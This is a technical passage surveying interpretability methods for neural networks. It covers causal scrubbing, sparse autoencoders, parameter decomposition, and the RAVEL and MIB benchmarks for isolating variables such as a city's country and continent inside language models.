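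The last row of the table shows that when the network itself processes both features together, each has a reading of 0.5. Some of the error therefore comes from interference that occurs even without the swap, and the swap increases the error for feature 2. The analyst could get readings of 1 for both features by setting the activation to (1, 1.73), but no combination of feature values between 0 and 1 would produce that activation.

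*Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (Englberger and Dhami, 2025) describes the same problem formally. When three concepts lie along three directions in a plane, the analyst can't treat a joint intervention as a set of independent interventions.

### Rewriting a polysemantic neuron as separate terms

One way to handle interference is to include it in the explanation as an error. Redwood Research showed how to do this with causal scrubbing, using a simple case of the model that Scherlis and colleagues analysed. Two independent inputs, x1 and x2, have mean 0 and variance 1, and the task is to compute

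y = a x1² + b x2².

The network has a single neuron, which squares a weighted sum of the inputs. With weights c and d and a constant e, its output is

(c x1 + d x2)² + e = c² x1² + d² x2² + 2cd x1 x2 + e.

The first two terms do what the task requires. The term 2cd x1 x2 is interference that appears only when both inputs are non-zero.

With the best choice of e, the formula that Scherlis and colleagues derived for the average squared error becomes

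(k − 1) [ (c² − a)² + (d² − b)² ] + 4c²d²,

where k is the average fourth power of an input (its kurtosis), which is larger for sparser inputs. Suppose that a and b are 1, and that each input is 0 on 90% of examples and otherwise 3.16 or −3.16, so that k is 10. Using the neuron for x1 alone gives a loss of 9. Sharing it equally gives a loss of 3.27 at best, of which 2.68 comes from interference. Sharing has no advantage when k is 3 or less, as it is for normally distributed inputs.

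To test this account, the analyst treats the neuron as a sum of separate terms. She hypothesizes that c² x1² handles the first variable, d² x2² handles the second, and the interference term carries no useful information. Causal scrubbing therefore replaces the interference term with its value on another random input. The errors now fall on different examples, but their average size is unchanged, so the scrubbed loss stays at about 3.27. Redwood Research takes this as reassurance that the network tolerates the interference and isn't doing anything more complicated.

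The explanation is incomplete if another part of the network compensates for the interference. Suppose that part subtracts half of the interference term, which reduces the loss caused by interference from 2.68 to 0.67. If the analyst resamples the interference and the correction from different inputs, they no longer cancel, and this loss rises to 3.35. The scrubbed loss is then too high, so she has to add the compensation to her hypothesis. If she resamples both from the same input, the correction still works, and she can't detect it from the average loss.

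Sampling each error separately can also make a hypothesis look too good. In its appendix, Redwood Research splits 2cd x1 x2 into two equal terms of cd x1 x2. In the network these terms always have the same value, but if scrubbing draws them from different inputs, they partly cancel. The loss from interference then halves to 1.34, and the total loss falls to 1.93, well below the network's real loss. With ten equal terms, interference would add only 0.27 to the loss. A hypothesis could therefore leave out something useful that the network does and still match the network's loss.

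Redwood Research suggested letting a second person challenge a hypothesis by adding details, such as a requirement that two terms come from the same input. If these details change the predicted loss considerably, the original hypothesis missed something important. Redwood had no solution for cases where the two people rewrite the network in incompatible ways.

The analyst also has to know the features in advance, since the method only tests a proposed rewriting. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* adds that the test can't distinguish hypotheses that compute the same function, so a good score doesn't show that these terms are the right ones. For a large network, the explanation would be as big as a version of the network with a separate neuron for every feature.

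### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) search for the features automatically. An SAE is a small network that learns from a component's activations, without labels or a causal model. Its encoder turns an activation vector h into a longer list of numbers f, called latents, and its decoder uses them to rebuild h:

f = ReLU(E h + r)

ĥ = D f + s

loss = average of [ |h − ĥ|² + λ (f1 + f2 + … + fn) ].

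Here E and D are matrices, and r and s are lists of constants. The first part of the loss measures how badly the SAE rebuilds the activation. The second penalises active latents, with λ setting the strength of the penalty. Each column of D usually has a fixed length, since otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the latents and enlarging the columns. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant called a TopK SAE, which keeps the k largest latents on each input and sets the rest to 0.

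Each latent is a candidate variable, and its column of D is its direction. To swap a latent, the analyst encodes the base and the source, copies the latent's value from the source encoding into the base encoding, and decodes the edited base encoding. In the 120-degree illustration, an SAE with one latent per feature would encode the base as (0, 1, 0). Copying the first latent from the source gives (1, 1, 0), which decodes to (0.5, 0.87). The network produces this same activation when features 1 and 2 are both present. The readout for feature 2 is now 0.5, compared with 0.25 after the coordinate swap. The remaining shortfall from 1 is due to interference between the two features in the network.

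Unlike a rotation, an SAE loses information. Replacing h with ĥ changes the network before the analyst has swapped anything, so she may need to add the base input's reconstruction error, h − ĥ, back to the decoded result. That error may contain information that the network uses. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) cites a test that replaced one layer of GPT-4 with the reconstruction from an SAE with 16 million latents. The altered model performed only as well as GPT-4 had after 10% of its training compute.

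Some of the error comes from the encoder's simplicity. Suppose the SAE in the illustration reads each feature along its own direction. When features 1 and 2 are both active, it gives each a value of 0.5 and rebuilds only half of the activation. No choice of E and r would let the encoder correctly recover both every feature active alone and every pair. A slower procedure could do so by searching for the non-negative feature values with the smallest sum that reproduce the activation. Here, those values are 1, 1 and 0.

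Such a search is an example of compressed sensing, which recovers sparse signals from a small number of measurements. Liu and colleagues explain that exact recovery is possible if few features are active at once and the compression roughly preserves the distances between sparse lists of features. For random directions, the number of dimensions needed grows in proportion to k ln(n/k), where n is the number of features and k is the largest number active together. With 10,000 features and at most ten active, this is about 69 times a constant. Meeting these conditions guarantees that the activation contains enough information to recover the features, but a trained SAE may not recover them.

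Liu and colleagues tested recovery by comparing networks that store the same features along different directions. Such networks score low on standard measures of similarity between activations. For random directions, the expected score is roughly the number of dimensions divided by the number of features, so two networks that store the same 1,000 features in 100 dimensions would score about 0.1. In simulations, SAEs trained with access to the true features brought the similarity close to 1 when there were enough dimensions for recovery. SAEs trained only on activations, as they must be for real networks because the true features are unknown, restored part of the similarity. In pretrained vision and language models, SAE latents were more similar across models than the raw activations were, which Liu and colleagues describe as consistent with superposition in real systems.

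### Features that split or merge

The researcher chooses the number of latents in an SAE, called its dictionary size, and this choice affects which features she finds. In a small dictionary, one latent may respond to dogs in general, while a larger dictionary may have separate latents for different breeds. Braun and colleagues call this feature splitting and point out that, at the extreme, a dictionary could have one latent for every example in the training data.

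Larger dictionaries can also merge variables that the network represents separately. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a 2024 essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes a hypothetical network that stores three colours and three shapes. Six latents would be enough to describe any coloured shape, but a larger SAE might learn nine, one for each combination.

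The sparsity penalty favours the dictionary with nine latents over the one with six. Suppose each colour and each shape has its own perpendicular direction of length 1. With six latents, a red circle activates "red" and "circle" at a strength of 1 each, for a penalty of 2λ. With nine latents, it activates a single "red circle" latent at a strength of 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. Both dictionaries rebuild the activation perfectly, but the larger one has no latent for colour alone, so the analyst can't copy the colour from a source input without also copying the shape.

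A latent therefore may not be one of the network's variables, even if we can clearly describe what activates it. For example, "red circle" is easy to understand, but the imagined network computes with colour and shape separately.

### Decomposing the weights

An SAE describes what a component contains, but not the operations the network performs on it. Parameter decomposition starts with the operations and divides the network's weights into parts. Braun and colleagues developed a version called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) and applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

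VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices, called subcomponents, plus a remainder:

W = u1 v1ᵀ + u2 v2ᵀ + … + Δ.

Each subcomponent reads the activation along one direction, v, and writes the result along another, u. Training keeps the remainder Δ small. The matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the method can handle features in superposition.

In the 120-degree illustration, the matrix that reads the three features has three rows and two columns. Standard matrix factorisations would divide it into at most two such parts, but VPD could use three, one for each feature. When only feature 2 is active, the subcomponent for feature 1 reads −0.5, which ReLU turns into 0, so removing all or part of that subcomponent does not change the output. The same is true for feature 3, so only the subcomponent for feature 2 matters on this input.

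To find subcomponents like these in a trained model, VPD uses a second network to estimate how important each one is at each token, from 0 to 1. If a subcomponent has an importance of 0.3, multiplying it by any number from 0.3 to 1 should barely change the model's output. The same should be true when any combination of subcomponents is scaled this way at once. There are too many combinations to test, so VPD tries some at random and searches for others that change the output as much as possible. The loss also penalises high importance and subcomponents that are important on many tokens.

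Braun and colleagues decomposed all 24 weight matrices in the model's attention layers and multilayer perceptrons, but not the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. They allowed 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 were in use after training. An average of 205 were active at each token.

The next table shows how well the decomposed model, without the remainder, predicted text. The last column gives the share of its total training compute that the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

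| Version of the model | Loss | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Less important subcomponents reduced at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Together, the subcomponents reproduce the model well. The smaller sets that are supposed to explain each prediction lose much more, although they still perform about as well as the SAE reconstruction of GPT-4, which replaced only one layer. (The two models are so different in size that the comparison is a loose one.)

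The decomposition was not robust to deliberate attack. The KL divergence from the original model's predictions (a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ) was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination, 3.84 after 80 steps and 25.3 after 160. Subcomponents that VPD had marked as unimportant could therefore change the output drastically in some combinations, so the estimates of importance hold only for fairly mild tests. Braun and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable.

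VPD was less prone to feature splitting than transcoders, relatives of SAEs that use sparse latents to predict a layer's output from its input. When Braun and colleagues trained VPD with half, twice and four times the original number of subcomponents, the number in use stayed about the same. Increasing the transcoders' dictionaries from about 4,000 to 32,000 latents increased the number in use, and further checks indicated that the extra latents were split versions of existing features, not new ones. VPD resists splitting because the output has to stay the same when unimportant subcomponents are partly switched on. If VPD divided one operation into many narrow copies, the unused copies would add to the active one and change the output.

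The advantage was smaller on other measures. When each method used its standard training objective, VPD reproduced the model more accurately than transcoders for a given number of active parts. That advantage disappeared when Braun and colleagues trained and tested the methods on a range of objectives, although VPD's accuracy depended less on its training objective. When the experimenters ignored importance values below 0.1, a language model judge rated VPD's subcomponents about as coherent as the latents of ordinary transcoders.

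Many of the subcomponents in the attention layers had weights in several heads. One in the second layer responded to forms of "to be" and similar verbs, and another to words such as "there" and "it" that often come before them. An analyst who studied each head separately could miss operations that span several heads. Braun and colleagues also used their understanding of the subcomponents to edit the weights by hand and change how the model predicts emoticons. This is more direct evidence that some subcomponents do what their descriptions suggest.

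### Are the features the network's own variables?

A complete list of directions might still not explain how a network computes. The essay on the "strong" feature hypothesis distinguishes the weak claim that networks represent some or many features as directions from the strong claim that they represent all or nearly all features this way. The author considers the weak claim well supported. Plans to make a network safe by listing and checking all its features depend on the strong claim, and on each feature having a meaning that people can understand in isolation.

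Some variables may be important to the computation without corresponding to anything in the input or output. For example, a program that repeats a step several times might use a counter to track the repetitions. Looking at the texts that activate the counter would reveal little. A causal model can include a counter, but only if the analyst thinks of it.

The essay also argues that a system can behave as if it knows something without storing it in any variable. AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves, may prefer one move because a long search found better positions after it. The preference results from the whole search, and the program may not store the reasons for it anywhere. The author doesn't expect to find a literal tree search inside a language model and uses the example to show that such a system is possible.

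Even a real variable can be hard to identify from the examples that activate it most strongly. While studying how small language models handle relative clauses, the author found latents that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural, but many of them appeared to have narrower roles over a whole dataset. The essay concludes that a feature's meaning depends on how the network uses it, which may vary with context.

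Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) give a partial theoretical reply in *From superposition to sparse codes*, which sets out conditions under which the features are more than a convenient description. They assume that hidden variables, such as whether an image contains an elephant, generate the data. Earlier mathematical results imply that a network trained to classify such data will, under certain conditions, represent those variables linearly. If few of the variables are active at once, compressed sensing can then recover them from the activations, though not their order.

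Klindt and colleagues illustrate the linear part with an image classifier. They added the network's activations for a picture of an elephant to those for a picture of a pink ball, and the sum was close to its activations for a picture of both. They found the same pattern in ten more examples, but not when they added pixels instead of activations. They also cite evidence that sparse features are easier to understand. In a study by Faruqui and colleagues, people correctly identified the word that didn't belong in a group 57% of the time when the groups were based on ordinary word vectors and 71% when they were based on sparse ones.

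The theory makes the strong assumptions that the network reached the best possible solution in training, that its task requires all the hidden variables, and that those variables can be worked out from the activations. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge that the idea of a true set of variables behind the data is controversial, but argue that the theory also works if the features are just functions of the data.

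Even if the assumptions hold, the recovered variables are the ones that describe the data. The loop counter is not one of them, so the theory doesn't answer that objection. It also doesn't show that the network uses a particular variable at a particular point. Showing that still requires an intervention.

Parameter decomposition starts with the operations in the weights, so it comes closer to the essay's suggestion that the computation may be primary and the features only a by-product. It still assumes that the network uses a small share of its parts on each input. If networks have a definite set of features, a large enough SAE should stop finding new ones. In 2024, the essay's author knew of no evidence that SAEs do this, even on toy models. The steady number of subcomponents in VPD is some evidence of a natural limit in one small language model, but separate runs might still find different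 subcomponents.

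## How well methods separate variables stored together

When a language model processes the word "Paris", a single activation vector can hold the city's country, continent and language. A method that has found the continent in that vector should be able to change it without changing the other two. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark that tests this. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with four to six attributes. The attributes for cities are country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and time zone.

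The experiments test Llama2-7B, a 32-layer language model, on entities and prompts for which it usually gives the right answer. Each intervention changes one vector of 4,096 numbers, the residual stream at the last token of the entity's name.

### Cause and isolation

Suppose the base input asks about Paris and the source input is "Tokyo is a large city". The analyst copies the feature thought to encode the continent from the source to the base, then checks the model's answers to several questions about Paris.

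| Question about Paris | Normal answer | Required after swapping the continent | Expected after swapping the whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | Europe | Asia | Asia |
| Country | France | France | Japan |
| Language | French | French | Japanese |

The first row tests cause, and the other two test isolation. For an attribute A, the scores are

Cause(A) = share of swaps after which a question about A gets the source's value

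Isolation(A) = share of swaps after which a question about another attribute keeps the base's value, averaged over the other attributes

Score(A) = ½ [Cause(A) + Isolation(A)].

Distributed alignment search (DAS) found a continent feature that changed the continent as intended in 86.4% of swaps on cities left out of training (the cause score). The other attributes kept their values 67.3% of the time (the isolation score), so the average of the two scores was 76.9. A version of DAS trained to protect the other attributes changed the continent less often (69.2%) but preserved the other attributes more often (92.1%), for an average of 80.7.

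Swapping the whole vector replaces every attribute. If the swap worked perfectly on two cities that differ in every attribute, it would score 100 on cause and 0 on isolation, which average to 50. Whole-vector swaps scored 40.5 on new entities. Since isolation can't be negative, the average cause score was at most 81, so many of the intended changes failed too.

An intervention that changes nothing also scores about 50, because it has perfect isolation and no causal effect. So 50 is a useful baseline for the results below, although the exact figure depends on how often the model answers correctly and how often the two entities share a value.

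### Five ways to choose the coordinates

A featuriser rewrites the vector in new coordinates, and the analyst selects which coordinates to swap. Huang and colleagues compared several featurisers, which differ in how much information about the attribute they receive.

Principal components aren't labeled with the attributes they carry, so the experimenters trained a linear classifier to predict the attribute, with a penalty that pushed most of its weights to zero. They then swapped the components the classifier used. They selected the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) in the same way. The SAE had 16,384 latents and was trained on 100,000 Wikipedia sentences for each type of entity.

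A neuron mask learns which of the original coordinates to swap. During training, each neuron's value is a blend of its base and source values. The loss rewards the source's answer and penalises large masks. DAS learns from the results of swaps too, but it can swap along any directions in the vector. The comparison also included an adversarial probe, which searches for a subspace whose removal prevents a linear classifier from predicting the attribute.

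Ordinary DAS rewards only cause. Huang and colleagues added isolation to the training objective:

loss(A) = cause loss(A) + average isolation loss over the other attributes.

The cause loss is small when the swap makes the model give the source's value of A, and each isolation loss is small when the model still gives the base's answer to a question about another attribute. The resulting method is called multi-task DAS, and the neuron mask has a multi-task version too.

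The table shows scores averaged over the five entity types. "New entities" did not appear in training, while "new prompts" are about entities from training but are worded in new ways.

| Method | Labels used to learn the coordinates or mask | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | none | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | none | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE | none | 48.6 | 46.8 |
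| Adversarial probe | attribute values | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Neuron mask | outcomes of swaps | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Multi-task neuron mask | outcomes of swaps | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS | outcomes of swaps | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | outcomes of swaps | 60.1 | 65.6 |

Multi-task DAS is the best method, but it scores only modestly higher than doing nothing, and several others show no clear improvement. A feature can score close to 50 without being useful. For language on new cities, the SAE scored 91.8 on isolation but only 5.0 on cause, because the selected latents had little effect on anything, including the other attributes.

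Using a larger feature, which means swapping more coordinates, generally raised cause and lowered isolation, so a method's combined score depends partly on the feature size the experimenters chose. The layer also had a large effect. For the country feature found by multi-task DAS, isolation rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, although cause was already fairly high at layer 8.

### The causal-variable track of MIB

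Huang and colleagues used one model and one kind of task, recalling an attribute of a named entity. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to more models and tasks. In one track of this benchmark, researchers match a variable in a causal model to features of a network. The main score for the match is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). The organisers use a private test set to evaluate submissions to a public leaderboard.

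The track has five tasks:

- Simple multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object. The causal model first finds the position of the correct answer and then looks up the letter printed there.
- School-level science questions in the same format, with the same causal model.
- Addition of two-digit numbers, where the variable is the carry from the ones column.
- A subset of RAVEL with the continent, country and language of cities.
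- Sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The variables are the identity and position of the repeated name.

The source inputs have to be chosen so that swapping different variables produces different answers. In the multiple-choice tasks, some sources have both a different correct position and different letters from the base. Swapping the position should produce the base's letter at the source's position, and swapping the answer should produce the source's letter. In the addition task, one base is 17 + 25 and its source is 30 + 47. The base has a carry and the source doesn't, so swapping the carry should change the answer from 42 to 32.

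Mueller and colleagues tested DAS and learned masks over three kinds of coordinates: neurons, principal components and the latents of publicly available SAEs. The next table shows the results for Llama-3.1 8B. Each cell gives the average IIA over layers, followed by the IIA in the best layer in brackets, both in per cent.

| Variable | DAS | Mask on neurons | Mask on principal components | Mask on SAE latents | Whole vector |
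|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer position, colour questions | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 53 (74) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| Answer letter, colour questions | 94 (100) | 86 (100) | 65 (99) | 80 (99) | 77 (100) |
| Answer position, science questions | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 72 (83) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
| Carry | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |
| Continent | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 62 (74) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
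| Country | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 48 (54) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
| Language | 63 (70) | 58 (64) | 53 (57) | 55 (57) | 47 (57) |

The whole-vector column shows which results are evidence of separation. For the answer letter, swapping the whole vector reaches 100% in the best layer, so a method can score perfectly without separating anything. The answer position is a better test, and DAS beats swapping the whole vector by 23 points there in the best layer. For country and language, the SAE latents do little or no better than swapping the whole vector in the best layer.

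DAS has the highest average for every variable in the table. On Gemma-2 2B, a smaller model, DAS again did best on the city attributes, reaching 85% for continent, 67% for country and 70% for language in its best layers. But on the letter in the science questions, the neuron mask scored 99% in its best layer, compared with 94% for DAS. A group of neurons is a subspace that DAS could in principle have found, so this gap probably comes from the training or the chosen size of the subspace.

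For the sentences about Mary and John, Mueller and colleagues examined the outputs of four attention heads in GPT-2 Small. They measured the squared error in predicting how strongly the model prefers one name to the other. Swapping whole heads gave errors of 2.45 for the position of the repeated name and 2.82 for its identity. DAS reduced these to 2.20 and 2.08. Assigning the two variables to different heads partly separated them, and looking inside the heads separated them further. There are no SAE results for this task.

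### Comparing DAS with SAEs when only one sees the labels

DAS trains on the same kind of intervention that the benchmarks score. It is given the variable being tested and adjusts its directions until swaps produce the required answers. An SAE learns from activations alone, with no labels for continents or carries. Mueller and colleagues therefore call DAS a "skyline", a target for methods that work without such labels, and write that its lead is unsurprising.

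The two benchmarks differ in how they select latents from the trained SAE. RAVEL uses a classifier to pick the latents that predict an attribute, but as with any probe, a latent may predict the attribute without affecting the answer. MIB trains a mask on the outcomes of swaps, so its selection uses the same kind of labels as DAS. The SAE's directions remain fixed, however, so if the network stores "continent" along a direction that the SAE has divided among latents that also carry other information, no choice of latents can isolate it.

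Comparing SAE latents with neurons removes most of this difference, since both sets of coordinates are fixed and both masks learn from the same labels. On Llama-3.1, neurons had a higher average than SAE latents for all seven variables in the table. On Gemma-2, the gap was small for city attributes, and in the best layer the SAE latents were one point ahead on continent and language. These results are stronger evidence against these SAEs than the comparison with DAS, because supervision cannot explain why the SAEs fail to improve on neurons.

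Reconstruction error may explain part of the shortfall in RAVEL, because the altered vector lacks anything the SAE fails to reconstruct. Huang and colleagues note that the SAE becomes less faithful to the model as this error grows.

SAEs can still be useful despite these results, because they can suggest variables that nobody had thought to test. DAS requires researchers to name the variable first and supply examples of what should happen when it changes. The benchmarks favour DAS because they measure how well each method isolates variables that are already known.

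### Names and numbers in a small transformer

Separation can work much better in a network trained on a simple task. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer with 12 layers and 37.8 million parameters to follow variable assignments. A short version of one of their programs is

k = 2

j = k

w = j

#w:

The last line queries the value of w, so the correct output is 2. The real programs had 17 lines, including irrelevant assignments, with up to four steps between the queried name and its number. After training, the network answered more than 99.9% of new programs correctly.

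To trace the number through the network, Wu and colleagues changed the 2 in the first line to another digit, recorded the activations, and copied them one location at a time into the original run. In many programs, the number moved along the chain of assignments from the 2 to the k on the right of the second line, then to the j on the right of the third, and finally to the query. Wu and colleagues compare the tokens' residual streams to addressable memory, in which a program finds a value's location by name. One attention head took part in both the second and third steps of the chain, which suggests that the network uses similar representations at each step.

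The network also kept part of a shortcut from earlier in training. It first guessed digits, with an accuracy of about 12%, and then learned to favour numbers in the first two lines, which raised accuracy to 56%. It later learned to follow the chain of assignments, but if the answer is on the first line, the number can still go straight to the final token in an early layer. A causal model that only follows assignments would therefore misdescribe how the network handles those programs.

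The memory works only if the vector at the end of a line such as "k = 2" holds both the name and the number. Wu and colleagues looked for the two in different principal components, using programs that the first-line shortcut could not solve. They used one sparse classifier to select ten components that predicted the number and another to select 26 that predicted the name. Swapping the ten components changed the number as intended in 92.2% of tests, and swapping the 26 changed the name as intended in 87.1%.

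These success rates are most comparable to RAVEL's cause score. They are good evidence that the components affect the intended variable, but a full test of separation would also check that swapping the number leaves the name unchanged, and vice versa.

The experimenters chose their components by much the same procedure that did so badly on RAVEL. One likely reason for the better result is that a program can assign any number to any name, so the network has to represent the two independently. In RAVEL, by contrast, a city's country usually determines its continent and often its language.

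### Numbers and units in a comparison

Language models also have to combine two variables when they answer a question such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" They could convert both lengths to the same unit and compare them, or they could compare the numbers and the units separately and add the results. Using base-10 logarithms, the number difference is log 110 − log 1.2 = 1.96, which favours the first length. The unit difference is log 0.01 − log 1 = −2, which favours the second. The sum is −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly larger.

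Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, found that models make most of their mistakes in close cases like this one, where the differences in number and unit nearly cancel. They then used simple linear models to predict how strongly Qwen3-4B-Base prefers one answer. When the lengths were nearly equal, the exact margin between them explained only 2% of the variation in the model's preference, while knowing just which number is larger and which unit is larger explained 76%.

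To test whether the two differences affect the answer, the researchers used DAS at the last token of the second unit. They took the number difference from one source input and the unit difference from another, and swapped both into the base input at once. The causal model adds the two values and chooses the first length if the result is positive. Across three training runs and four layers, IIA was between 0.88 and 0.96 (chance was 0.5). DAS did less well with other sets of variables, including one with both lengths converted to a common scale.

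Taking the two values from different inputs partly tests whether the variables are separated. If the subspace for numbers also carried the unit difference from its own source, that difference would often conflict with the one from the other source and lead to the wrong answer. But the swap always replaces both variables, so its score doesn't show whether changing only one would leave the base input's value of the other unchanged.

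The DAS result is also less specific than the claim that the model uses crude rules. The causal model adds the exact differences, which always gives the right answer on an ordinary question. The linear models, however, suggest that Qwen relies heavily on which number and which unit is larger. High IIA is stronger evidence for the choice of variables than for a particular way of combining them. Sasaki and colleagues accept that their account doesn't uniquely identify the model's mechanism.

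### When no method can separate two attributes

In RAVEL, all five methods that used labels had trouble separating the same pairs of attributes: country and language, and latitude and longitude. Multi-task DAS could preserve the other attributes when it swapped a city's language, but only by losing most of the intended effect. On new prompts, it scored 90.3 for isolation (leaving other attributes unchanged) and 20.0 for cause (changing the language).

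Verbs are a more extreme case. Their attributes are definition, past tense, pronunciation and third-person singular. On verbs left out of training, ordinary DAS could change the past tense 92.0% of the time (its cause score), but its isolation score was only 11.9. Multi-task DAS raised isolation to 88.4 but lowered cause to 1.2. We would expect this pattern if the vector stores which verb it is and later layers compute the past tense from that. This location would then have no separate variable for the past tense, although the model can still compute it.

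The agreement between methods is some evidence that the limit lies in the model, but it is weaker evidence than five independent failures would be, because all five methods examine the same vector and look for a group of neurons or a linear subspace. If the model stores language at another token, or encodes it in a way that no linear subspace can isolate, all five would miss it. It is also unclear whether the model or the method explains the low scores for the carry variable in MIB, where DAS reached only 35% on Gemma-2 and 65% on Llama-3.1 in the best layers. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models either have no carry variable or represent it non-linearly.

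Several tests could help distinguish a failed method from a variable that isn't there. The simplest is to compare the method's performance on training examples and new ones. If it isolates language for the cities it was trained on but not for others, it may need more data. If it fails even on the training cities, after several runs and with different subspace sizes, language is less likely to have a separate linear subspace at that location. Repeating the search at other layers and tokens would show whether the variables separate elsewhere, as country partly did between layers 8 and 16.

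RAVEL's causal model might also be wrong. It treats country and language as independent, but Llama2 may work out the language from the country. In that case, changing the country *should* change the language, and a method that captures this would score lower even though it describes Llama2 correctly. Ordinary DAS, when trained to find language, could also succeed by swapping the country, which could explain why each feature affects both attributes. Cities such as Geneva and Zurich, which share a country but not a main language, would be a useful test. If Llama2 gives the right language for both, it must be using something besides the country, and swaps between such cities could show where that information is.

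Some of the overlap comes from how the benchmark phrases its answers. Many time zone names, such as "Europe/Moscow", begin with a continent. When DAS swapped a city's continent, the time zone changed 62% of the time. Asking for the difference from Greenwich Mean Time instead would help show how much of this effect comes from the shared word.

Researchers can also check whether two subspaces found separately do different things. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* considers three ways a model might choose a pronoun for a technician: recall the one used for the technician earlier, repeat the most recent pronoun, or follow a gender stereotype. The researchers trained a rotation for each mechanism with Boundless DAS, then froze all three and tested them on datasets that were each designed to isolate one mechanism. In Gemma-2 9B, where all three rotations came from the same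 layer, the recency rotation had an IIA of 0.99 on the recency data, while recall had 0.26 and stereotype 0.14. On the stereotype data, recency had 0.00, recall 0.44 and stereotype 0.70.

Recency is therefore clearly distinct. The study concludes that the other two behave like one overlapping subspace, because their scores tended to rise and fall together across models. However, two different subspaces with similar effects could also produce similar scores. Measuring the angles between the subspaces would test this more directly.

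## Continuous variables and approximate matching of values

Causal scrubbing requires a second input on which the variable has the same value as on the base input. Such inputs are easy to find when the variable is the sum of two digits. But if a network adds two lengths measured to eight decimal places, a dataset of a million examples may contain only one pair with a sum of 4.13720586. The analyst can then only draw the base input itself, so the replacement activation is identical to the original and the test passes whether or not the hypothesis is correct.

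Interchange interventions can copy a continuous value from any source input, but exact-match scoring counts every small error in the output as a failure. A network that adds real numbers could be within 0.001 of the program's answer after every swap and still have an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 0%.

To match continuous values approximately, the analyst can merge nearby values into bins, accept any output close enough to the program's, or predict the activation from the variable and treat the remainder as error.

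### Merging values

Geiger and colleagues (2025) define a value merge as a set of functions, one per variable, that map old values to new ones and may give several old values the same new one. The variables stay the same. Merging can improve an explanation. In an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, a bird trained to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson target. Saying that crimson caused the peck wrongly suggests that the bird would have ignored scarlet. Merging all the shades into "red" loses nothing that matters, because the bird treats them alike.

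Merging goes wrong when the merged values have different effects. Geiger and colleagues simplify a small network that finds the larger of two positive numbers, x1 and x2:

Y1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

Y2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)

Y3 = x1 + x2

output = ½ (Y1 + Y2 + Y3)

For the inputs 9 and 2, the three neurons hold 7, 0 and 11, and the output is 9. The simplification removes Y3 and connects the inputs directly to the output. It then combines Y1 and Y2 into one variable and reduces that variable's values to two, which indicate which input is larger. The resulting program returns x1 if the first input is larger and x2 if the second is.

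This program gives the correct maximum on every input, but it does not match the network under interventions. Suppose the base is (4, 1) and the source is (9, 2). The first number is larger in both, so the program still returns 4 after the merged variable is copied from the source. Copying Y1 and Y2 from the source into the network gives ½(7 + 0 + 5) = 6. The merged variable is the same whether Y1 is 3 or 7, but the network's output is not. Geiger and colleagues present the program as a constructive abstraction of the network, but this claim is too strong because it would require the program and the network to agree after this intervention.

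Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, call the missing requirement the abstract invariance condition. It allows two values to be merged only if they have the same downstream effects. Total cholesterol violates the condition because it adds LDL, which raises the risk of heart disease, to HDL, which lowers it. The effect of raising someone's total cholesterol is therefore ambiguous.

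The main example has three insurance plans. Plans 1 and 3 lead to approval of 90% of claims, and plan 2 leads to approval of 10%. Plans 1 and 2 are cheap, so an analyst might merge them, but then "give this customer a cheap plan" could mean either a 90% or a 10% chance of approval.

Xia and Bareinboim propose a "projected abstraction", which treats a merged value as a probability distribution over the original ones. Choosing "cheap" then means drawing one of the cheap plans at random. In their example, plan 1 has a 90% chance of approval and plan 2 has a 10% chance. One company offers plan 1 four times as often as plan 2, and another does the reverse. If the draw follows these proportions, a cheap plan from the first company has a 74% chance of approval (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), and one from the second has a 26% chance. Knowing the company therefore helps us predict approval even when we know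 the plan is cheap, although in the original model the company affects approval only through the exact plan.

The theory assumes that each variable has a finite number of values, so an analyst would first have to divide the range of real-valued activations into small intervals. Xia and Bareinboim tested it on causal inference with images, not on the internal variables of a trained network.

### Accepting a tolerance

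A less drastic solution is to keep the continuous values and measure how far the network's states are from the program's. Geiger and colleagues define approximate abstraction using a measure of distance or similarity between these states, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic such as the mean. Combining these gives a single number, which the analyst compares with a cutoff. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the special case that scores each output as the same or different and averages the scores.

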